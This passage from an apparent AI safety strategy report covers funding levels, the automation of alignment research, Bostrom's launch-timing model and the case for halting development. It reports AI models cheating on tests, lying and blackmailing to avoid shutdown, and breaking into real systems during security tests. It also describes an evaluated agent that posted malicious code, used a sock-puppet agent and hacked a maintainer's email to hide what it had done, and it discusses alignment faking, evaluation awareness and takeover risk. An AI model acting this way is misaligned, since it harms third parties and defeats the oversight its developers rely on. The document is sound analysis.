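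### How much others are doing

Philanthropic money is the easiest part of default effort to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform last updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders. Their figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | For 2025, a fund for AI ($324m) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85m) |
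| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | "AI resilience", which includes defence against biological and cyber threats |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Money it directs for donors; the 2026 figure is a target from hiring material it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | For 2026, an upper limit across its focus areas, which include the welfare of AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | Mainly safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia |
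| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly work on existential risk from AI |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m | Mixed, with many grants to individuals and new organisations |

Some money is counted twice because a few of these funders give to others on the list, though Manifund doesn't expect this to change the total much. The bigger problem for a funder trying to locate the middle band is that "AI safety" covers so much besides alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, also deals with AI's effects on young people, and by November it had not published a list of grants.

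Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a somewhat narrower count, covering technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient committed $168 million to these in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. But a commitment can pay for several years of work. Recent ones include more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for the forecasting group Epoch AI. The amount of research in 2026 has therefore probably grown less than the commitments have.

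The number of people has also grown more slowly than the money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21% a year. These counts are intuitive guesses based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that new editions keep raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. Unless hiring has sped up sharply since 2025, much of the new money is going to things other than additional staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget more for computing power and competitive salaries, and says its own staff's time is the main limit on doing more.

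Governments contribute staff as well as money. In the 2025 count, the UK AI Security Institute had 75 people, the European AI Office had 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had ten. The UK institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for research, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, according to Manifund. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control and similar subjects.

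Estimates for the companies depend heavily on who counts as safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared their investment in safety roles to "a rounding error". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, puts the count at about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them are at OpenAI, where the field analysis had counted only 15 technical safety researchers some months earlier. Hiring is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The field analysis was meant to count only teams that advance safety research full-time, while Olson's figure covers people who work on making the companies' systems safe. Mentat complains that nobody has defined what that work includes.

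Computing power is another measure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate for one week, 13 to 20 July. OpenAI has said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). That money pays for watching models rather than for research on how to align them. OpenAI gave the figure in August, when it also paused some training. A month earlier, a group of its AI agents had hacked the developer platform Hugging Face over several days. This looks like the thermostat effect, in which warning signs lead to more safety effort. A funder who ignores this effect will place the middle band too far toward the easy end.

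More philanthropic money may be coming too. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses Nan Ransohoff's estimate that about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets could support $37–100 billion of giving a year across all causes. Much of that wealth is hard to sell quickly, and its owners may prefer other causes. But if 5% of that $37 billion went to AI safety, it would match everything Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving is preparing for such an increase, though it says nobody knows how large it will be or when it will come. A grant that pays for work in 2028 should therefore suit the middle band of 2028, which may cover much harder worlds than today's.

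Even so, human effort is small compared with some estimates of what alignment might take. According to the person-year estimates for Olah's diagram, 600 researchers would need 25 to 50 years to match the work on steam engine safety, and nearly 6,000 years to match the work on rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme. Person-years are a crude measure, since one good idea can replace years of labour. But if alignment needs as much work as Apollo within a decade, no plausible amount of hiring will be enough, and that world can belong to the middle band only if AI systems do most of the research.

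### When AI systems do alignment research

AI systems already do much of the routine work. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the company, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Claude was also running standard experiments, auditing other models and reading most of the transcripts that researchers used to read themselves.

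Research has sped up much less than these shares suggest. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies that the tools raised a team's output by about 11% to 33%. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. So far, automation has probably moved the middle band less than the growth in funding has.

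A system that can do all of alignment research would bring the larger change. Leike argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They would be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field. If humans could have solved the problem, he reasons, so can a model of human ability.

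Suppose this works and raises default effort from 100 units to 1,000. In a world where M is 100, the chance of survival rises from 50% to 91%, so default effort nearly suffices. In a much harder world, where M is 10,000, it rises from 1% to 9%, which brings that world close to the middle band. One more unit of human work in the first world now adds about 0.008 percentage points to the chance of survival, down from 0.25. The loss is smaller for a grant that buys computing time for automated researchers, because each dollar buys more work as those researchers become cheaper.

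The example assumes a fixed deadline, but the same systems would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, argues that fully automated AI research could make four or five years of progress in one, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). If safety research also went five times as fast, researchers would do as much of it before AI reached any given level of capability as they would have without automation, so the band would not move. But people still working at human speed would have only a fifth of the time before AI reached that level.

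Safety research might speed up less than other AI research. Developers can easily check whether a new training method makes a model better at coding, but judging whether a theory of deception is sound is what Leike calls a "hard fuzzy task". Anthropic's researchers worked on overseeing such tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. Leike expects to avoid the problem by concentrating on the parts of alignment that researchers can measure, such as how often an auditing model can provoke misbehaviour. Where taste matters, models could try many ideas and replicate the most promising results. The pace of safety research also depends on how companies divide their resources. If they spread automated researchers in the way Anthropic spread its computing power in that week of July, about one in 17 would work on safety.

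Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, supports automating alignment research, but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he gives four reasons why people still need to work on the hard parts. Automation will come gradually, so humans may still be doing much of the work when the hard parts arrive. People who have never worked on those problems won't know what to ask of an automated researcher or whether it is succeeding. Automating the research may also take more time than a race between companies allows. And aligning the automated researcher could itself require solving some of the hard problems.

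Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on Leike's essay, is that copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, would tend to make the same mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes. People could not simply check the doubtful parts, because research involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot or which result looks interesting.

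If trust is the obstacle, automation does not help every world equally. Suppose it raises default effort from 100 to 1,000 units only in worlds where ordinary training produces trustworthy automated researchers. In such a world with M at 100, the chance of survival rises from 50% to 91%. In a world with M at 1,000, where the automated researchers can't be trusted, it stays at 9%. Fewer worlds remain in the middle band, so Forethought's formula implies that the typical grant loses value even if the overall chance of survival rises. Work on making the first automated researchers trustworthy is an exception, since it could determine which of the two groups a world falls into.

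### Evidence from current models

The best news for alignment comes from models that companies have already released. In early 2025, researchers had reason to fear that more reinforcement learning would make models less aligned. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests that its code had to pass, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he now says aged badly. Anthropic prefers to measure alignment with an automated audit. One model sets up a scenario, such as a shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to lead it into misbehaviour. A second model judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on this audit in September 2025 than its predecessors had in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about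 as well as Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's researchers used simple remedies to stop models from misbehaving when they act as agents. They added some examples and prompts to the training data and adjusted the reward, and the misbehaviour fell to about zero in their tests. This is fairly strong evidence against worlds in which alignment fails as soon as companies scale up reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence about superhuman systems. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and he regards the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved.

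*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) describes a similar situation. More capable models had become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but not quickly enough to keep up with the rising stakes. A world can stay in the middle band despite steady progress if systems become dangerous faster than they become reliable.

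Hubinger also thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned, but that researchers have barely encountered the problems expected to make alignment hard. One is that people can't reliably oversee a system smarter than they are. With today's models, a person can read a transcript, see what went wrong and correct it. People can no longer do this when the work becomes too complex for them to judge. In November 2025, Hubinger thought that this had not happened yet, so good results from current oversight are weak evidence of how well it will work later.

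The other reason is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons and then behave badly where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the probability of three ways this might become catastrophic.

The first was that scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would alone be enough to produce a misaligned system. He put the probability of this at 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5% because much larger models have remained predictors without goals. This is a small update toward easier worlds, since he never thought most of the danger came from pre-training.

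The second, at 10–15%, was that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned persona, one of the many characters a model learns to imitate from human text. This has happened, but so far the personas have been easy to catch because they write down their bad intentions in their reasoning and reveal themselves in invented scenarios. Hubinger doubts this will last. A weak model can play a science fiction villain fairly well but imitates a real superintelligence poorly. As models improve, training may favour the superintelligent character, which could be far better at hiding.

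He gave the third problem, long-horizon training, the highest odds, at 20–25%. Companies have good commercial reasons to train systems to pursue goals in the world for months, for instance by running a business. Such training rewards acquiring resources and influence, and might produce a coherent agent with goals of its own. Most such agents would want to appear aligned during training so that nobody changes their goals, and rewarding good results would then no longer correct them. Hubinger wrote that companies had done too little of this training for anyone to know whether this would happen. If his last two figures still stand and the three problems are independent, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic is about 29% to 39%.

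Several findings from 2026 count against the easy end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of the model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. This supports the worry that reinforcement learning teaches models to please whoever scores them. The experiment doesn't show how well safety training can counteract this, so it should reduce confidence in the easiest worlds without making the hard ones much more likely.

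Real incidents are harder to dismiss because they involved models that had received safety training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

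Another case did involve deception. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts how a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It set up a second agent that posed as a user of the software and argued for the malicious change, and hacked the maintainer's email. On Martin's scale, a system that hides its actions from people belongs above the easy levels. But investigators found out, so the case is better evidence that alignment takes serious work than that it is hopeless.

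The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the newest models are harder for people to oversee, which also suggests that alignment is more difficult.

### Updating on good behaviour

Anthropic cautions that the most pessimistic worlds may look like optimistic ones until late. This gives funders a reason to shift less probability from hard worlds to easy ones than they otherwise would after each year without a catastrophe, or each model that passes its tests. In *Core views on AI safety*, it adds that the signs of a pessimistic scenario may be "sudden and hard to spot", and that people should act as though they might be in one until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't.

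A hard world could produce a clean record for several reasons. Its worst problems may not arise until systems are more capable. Models may also recognise tests. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, says they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Developers in easy and hard worlds alike remove whatever misbehaviour they can see, so the visible behaviour that remains tends to look good in both.

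Omar, one of the three funders from the earlier example, gives probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% to the easy, middle and hard worlds. Suppose he thinks a new model has a 90% chance of passing its tests in the easy world, 60% in the middle one and 30% in the hard one. If it passes, his probabilities become 45%, 40% and 15% by Bayes' rule. His estimate of the overall chance of survival rises from 50% to about 64%.

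Now suppose that the hard world looks like the easy one at this stage, so the model has a 90% chance of passing in both. A pass then changes Omar's probabilities to about 35%, 31% and 35%. His chance of survival stays at 50%, but the middle world becomes less likely and the other two more likely, and the gain from a 1% increase in effort falls by about a fifth. If the model fails, the probability of the middle world rises to 73% and the gain goes up by two-thirds. Visible trouble can therefore be a reason to spend more on alignment even when it doesn't make catastrophe more likely, because it suggests a problem that people can find and work on.

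The test results in this example are invented, and the conclusion depends on how closely results in a hard world would resemble those in an easy one. Researchers can learn something about this by looking inside models. Leike reports that Anthropic used such methods to estimate how much of Claude's good results came from recognising tests. For Opus 4.5, the researchers removed a set of training data that had made the model unusually aware of being evaluated. The finished model was less aware of evaluation and much less misaligned, so he thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the progress. This makes the good behaviour of 2025's models more informative. Researchers will need to check again with each generation, because models in a hard world would get better at hiding their motives from testers.

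### The range of informed opinion

People who know this evidence well still disagree widely. Most of them publish a probability of catastrophe rather than a distribution over difficulty, and those probabilities don't all refer to the same event or period. The figures come from podcasts, lectures and essays, so they aren't a representative sample of researchers' views.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, is near the low end. He put his probability of doom at 5% in July 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He no longer considers global coordination on AI plausible, and his hopes rest on aligned AI systems recognising shared notions of good and forming coalitions to defend them. Someone with that view would seem to put most of the probability near the easy end, at least as far as human efforts are concerned.

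Leike gives no number but says he has never been more optimistic. He thinks alignment is solvable but that people still have to solve it. This puts his main scenario in the easier part of the middle band or just below it, depending on how much of the work Anthropic and its competitors do unprompted. Hubinger considers an Apollo-sized problem very possible and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. His distribution therefore extends to harder problems than Leike's, with a thinner tail of nearly hopeless worlds.

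Greenblatt's published figures are the most informative about how much effort matters. In August 2026 he put the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites his estimate that political will, international coordination and large investments in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". The difference between the two figures is only a rough guide because they cover different outcomes, but it suggests he thinks effort could remove around 30 percentage points of risk. Most of that reduction would take an effort by governments and companies that no single funder could pay for.

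Christiano is more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as saying that if development continues as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". That estimate depends on both how hard alignment is and how soon systems capable of a takeover are built.

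In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and a risk of takeover in that year well above 10% if they go at full speed without costly precautions. If only a superintelligence could take over, his estimates imply a chance of well over 30% that developers who rush would lose control of the first one they build.

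Such a figure could come from a distribution like Ruth's, in which the outcome is open, or from one like Ines's, in which it is nearly settled but nobody knows which way. Patel's summary points more toward Ruth's. It says Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution as they improve. He also hopes governments will slow development down, so he considers the time available for alignment research open too.

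## What safety money can do if alignment is easy or cannot be solved in time

Christiano hopes that governments will slow AI development, and safety budgets can pay for work toward that as well as for alignment research. Safeguards against misuse, or a treaty to stop development, might do a lot of good in worlds where alignment research does little.

### Dangers that remain when alignment is easy

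At levels 1–3 of Martin's scale, the methods work only if developers use them carefully. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* warns that even here, giving a powerful system a clearly oversimplified objective will lead to catastrophe unless someone intervenes. A company might train a system to maximise user engagement or reported satisfaction, which are easy to measure but leave out much of what people want.

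This is still misalignment, because the system does something its developers didn't intend. Funders can reduce the risk by paying for incident reporting, outside audits or work on regulation, which are the normal ways of making complicated software reliable.

Developers might also choose to give their AI systems a crude target because they fear losing customers to a less scrupulous competitor. They might then hand these systems more and more decisions and resources. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* doesn't count this "race to the bottom" as an alignment failure, since the systems do what their developers want. Like misuse, it can happen at any level of difficulty and matters relatively more in easy worlds. Better alignment methods wouldn't prevent it, but rules that bind every competitor might.

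Misuse and the concentration of power also need different remedies. A system that faithfully serves its user is more dangerous if the user wants a biological weapon. A small group in control of obedient systems might no longer need the officials, soldiers and employees who could otherwise refuse to help it seize power. A funder could pay for defences against biological attacks, or for legal limits on who may direct the most capable systems and for what purpose.

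A funder's total spending on "AI safety" is therefore a poor measure of how well it has prepared for worlds where alignment is easy. A funder that becomes more confident that alignment is easy has a reason to move money from alignment research to work on these other dangers. Some of that work is valuable only if alignment succeeds. For example, a law that stops a company from seizing power in 2035 is of little use if a misaligned system has already seized it.

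### Stopping development

Even if alignment can't be solved in time, people can avoid a catastrophe by not building the systems that would cause it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit among the first to work on alignment, has reorganised itself around this idea. Until about 2022 it focused mainly on technical research. In late 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI changed course in 2023, and for 2024 it ranked policy and communication above research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI that is smarter than people.

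MIRI said it made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because officials and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. MIRI was following the logic of the four steps from a different starting point. It thinks the actual world is almost certainly at the hard end, so it looks for work that could change the outcome there.

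MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, much of it into how a halt could work. One result of that research, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), proposes an agreement that would stop dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. MIRI also wants to prepare smaller steps that a willing politician could take immediately, such as laws requiring tamper-proof monitoring of how AI chips are used.

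This budget is about 0.4% of the $1.85 billion that the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026. Other groups also campaign for a halt, but if their budgets are similarly small, an extra dollar is a much larger share of the effort than it would be in alignment research. But MIRI is no longer short of money. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI raised only $3.4 million of the $6 million it sought in December 2025, but then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These gifts roughly tripled its reserves, so further donations to MIRI will probably achieve less than earlier ones.

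Anthropic also has a plan for a pessimistic scenario. *Core views on AI safety* says the company would collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could work to prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic scenario, this might mean halting AI progress while people concentrate on safety research. Alignment research can therefore be useful even if it never produces a working method, because well-documented failures might persuade governments to act.

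This plan is weak because it relies on a company to publish evidence against its own business while racing its competitors. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). A funder who takes seriously the possibility that alignment cannot be solved in time may prefer to pay for such evidence from researchers who don't depend on the companies.

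The value of a halt depends on why alignment is hard. If researchers only need more time, a halt can provide it. If no amount of ordinary research would be enough, the halt has to last indefinitely or until people find another route. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, hope to enhance human intelligence and have the resulting smarter people work on alignment. Critics expect this to take decades at best, which would require a halt at least that long.

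### Bostrom's model of when to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait before anyone launches a superintelligent system. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately.

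If people had to choose between launching now and never launching, launching would give an average of 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of success, and never launching would give 40 years, so launching would be better unless the risk of failure were above 97%.

If people can wait, safety work lowers the risk each year, but some of them die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that waiting beats launching at once only when

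initial risk > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk starts above 69%. The threshold is 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 3% if it halves each year. The best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* follow this pattern.

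| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

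In the basic model, delaying launch is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial and falls fast enough. The exception is that people should never launch if the risk is above 97% and isn't falling at all. Very fast progress in reducing the risk also shortens the delay, because the work is soon finished.

The model can also be used to estimate the value of a halt in Omar's three worlds, where the risk of catastrophe is 2%, 50% and 98%. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year. In the easy world, the best policy is to launch at once. In the middle world, it is to wait 9.4 years, which raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. In the hard world, it is to wait nearly 16 years, which raises life expectancy from 28 years to about 780. But if the risk in the hard world never falls, the best policy is a permanent ban, which raises life expectancy only from 28 years to 40. For people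 alive today, a halt in a hard world is therefore valuable mostly because researchers can use the time to reduce the risk.

These results depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount future years of life at 3% a year, they should never launch if the risk stays at 50%, and they should wait 29 years if it starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, they should again launch at once in both cases.

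In a later version of the model, safety research can speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. In one scenario, developers reach that point in five years. The risk falls by 10% a year until then, then at an annual rate of 70% for a few months, and more slowly after that. The best pause before full deployment is about four months if the initial risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50% and 4.9 years if it is 99%. If people could also speed up development, then at an initial risk of 20% they should launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A funder who accepts this advice would pay for the means to impose a short pause late in development rather than a campaign to halt development now.

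Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, who matter a great deal to many funders of AI safety. In a reply under the forum version, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, but Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

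Including future generations favours much longer delays. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, that an aligned superintelligence could reduce. Suppose those other risks add up to 0.1% a year, a successful launch would remove them, and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if the launch is delayed about 38 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. Bostrom's basic model gives 9.4 years for the same AI risk. Even on this view, waiting helps only if the risk from AI falls, since the other risks accumulate in the meantime.

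### Whether a halt is possible, and what it could cost

There are two main objections to spending safety money on a halt. One is that no funder can do much to bring it about, because rival companies and governments would have to stop together and check that nobody was cheating. The other is that if alignment is actually of intermediate difficulty, policies designed for the hard end could disrupt an effort that had a fair chance of success.

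Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or work in secret. An exemption for national security might shift the work to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once it ended. AI companies might respond to a campaign for a pause by uniting against it and pushing safety researchers aside. Governments might also turn a short moratorium into a permanent ban. The risks vary with the kind of pause. If a leading developer slows down on its own, no new authorities are needed to enforce the pause, but it ends when a competitor catches up, and today's leads last only a few months. A global ban could last much longer, but would need strict enforcement and would be harder to undo.

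Supporters of a halt can accept much of this and still think a halt is a better bet than alignment work in a hard world. If alignment work has a 2% chance of success there, a treaty could be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely. They can also point to several developments in 2026 that make a treaty look less far-fetched.

The most important is probably a statement signed by about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces it in full in *Import AI 467* and regards such statements as an essential first step. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask for a halt. They say that every company and country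 is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. This supports both the worry about coordination and the case for paying people to work on it.

Public debate has changed too. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #185* describes people finally admitting that they think AI might kill everyone, and credits Coxon's resignation with turning a trickle of such admissions into an "avalanche". It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill on AI. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions the institute's own call for the United States to lead a global halt, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse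 Tyson's support for a treaty. MIRI has also compiled Chinese statements since 2017 that express willingness to engage on global AI governance.

These developments suggest that the politics are less settled than they were in 2023, though they don't show that a major government is ready to stop. Being willing to discuss governance is a much smaller step than agreeing to inspections of data centres, and many of the people who signed the employees' statement still work on more capable systems. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, if the chance of a treaty rose from 0.1% to 5%, a given percentage increase in campaigning would raise that chance by almost 50 times as much as before. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how money could do far more to bring about a treaty even while it remained unlikely.

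### A middle band for each kind of intervention

Omar can use his three worlds, with their probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, to compare alignment research with the other two kinds of work. Suppose he is considering three grants:

- The first pays for alignment research and raises total effort by 1%.
- The second lowers the risk of catastrophic misuse by one percentage point in every world. Omar counts this as a benefit only if alignment succeeds.
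- The third raises the chance of a global halt by one percentage point. He assumes that after a halt the world has an 80% chance of eventually coming through safely, however difficult alignment is.

The table shows how many percentage points each grant adds to the chance of a good outcome, with the effect in each world multiplied by Omar's probability for that world.

| Grant | Easy world | Middle world | Hard world | Total |
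|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | +0.006 | +0.100 | +0.006 | +0.112 |
| Protection against misuse | +0.294 | +0.200 | +0.006 | +0.500 |
| Campaign for a halt | −0.054 | +0.120 | +0.234 | +0.300 |

The size of each effect is invented, so the totals can't be used to rank the grants. The important result is where each grant helps. As before, alignment research helps mostly in the middle world, and protection against misuse helps most in the easy one. The halt helps most in the hard world but does harm in the easy one, where it lowers the chance of success from 98% to 80%.

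The halt also shows why the second objection matters. If a halt led to a good outcome 45% of the time instead of 80%, it would still help a great deal in the hard world. But it would make the middle world slightly worse and the easy world much worse, so the campaign would do harm on balance. With Omar's probabilities, a halt is worth having only if it leads to a good outcome more than half the time.

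Governments could avoid much of this harm if they stopped development only after strong signs that alignment was failing. MIRI's strategy for 2024 included a fallback of this kind, an "off switch" consisting of the legal and technical means to halt development later. In Omar's example, halting only in the hard world would keep the gain of 0.234 points and cause no loss elsewhere. In practice, governments would sometimes misjudge which world they were in, especially if hard worlds look like easy ones until late.

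Even imperfect tests can help. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If people don't know the initial risk and developers reach the critical point in five years, as in his earlier scenario, the best fixed pause lasts 1.5 years and leaves an average risk of 15.1% at launch. With the tests, the average pause is about three years and the average risk is 11.5%. The tests help only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

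Whether money is wasted at the easy and hard ends therefore depends on the work it funds, because different kinds of work can change the outcome in different worlds. Alignment research can change it between the two ends, while a halt can change it wherever the risk is high enough to justify stopping, including at the hard end. The limit there is political, because a campaign for a halt achieves little if governments would stop anyway or would refuse regardless. A funder who judged Omar's campaign grant only by its effect in the middle world would miss most of its benefit, as well as the harm it could do if alignment turned out to be easy.

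## Choosing safety projects by the worlds in which they help

Alignment research projects differ in the worlds where they help, and some do harm where alignment is harder than their designers expected. A grantmaker with a fixed safety budget therefore has to decide which worlds to fund projects for. Four rules for making this decision have some support among researchers, and they often lead to different choices.

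### Four rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to condition on the middle band, which means planning as if alignment were of intermediate difficulty and funding whatever helps most there. Its main advantage is that people who disagree about how likely the middle band is can still agree on how to rank projects that matter only there. The rule also saves work, because funders have to estimate what a project would do in only one kind of world, which is already hard. For someone with Omar's beliefs, that estimate would still capture about 90% of the benefit of general alignment research.

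A funder could instead spread work across the levels of difficulty in proportion to how likely each one is. This helps to support work that people with strong opinions about the difficulty neglect, such as AI control, the study of safeguards that stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is deceptive and tries to. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may expect control to fail against a superintelligence, while someone who thinks alignment is easy may consider it unnecessary. If everybody holds one of these views, nobody works on control, even though it might be what a world of intermediate difficulty needs. Spreading the work also suits researchers' abilities, since a person who makes good progress on an easier version of the problem may make none on the worst case.

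This rule is exactly right if each level of difficulty needs its own kind of work and doubling the right kind always adds the same amount to the chance of success. If everyone together spends xᵢ on work for level i, which has probability pᵢ, one more unit of spending there does good in proportion to pᵢ/xᵢ. Total spending does the most good when this ratio is the same for every level, so each xᵢ should be proportional to pᵢ.

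Doubling the effort adds almost nothing if alignment is very easy or very hard, so those levels of difficulty should get little alignment money however likely they are. Any target proportions also apply to the whole field's spending, so a funder should account for what others have already spent. Suppose three kinds of work have a 30%, 40% and 30% chance of being the kind that alignment needs, and others have put 60, 35 and 5 units into them. A funder with 10 units should put them all into the third kind. Splitting them 3, 4 and 3 to match the probabilities would do about 40% less good.

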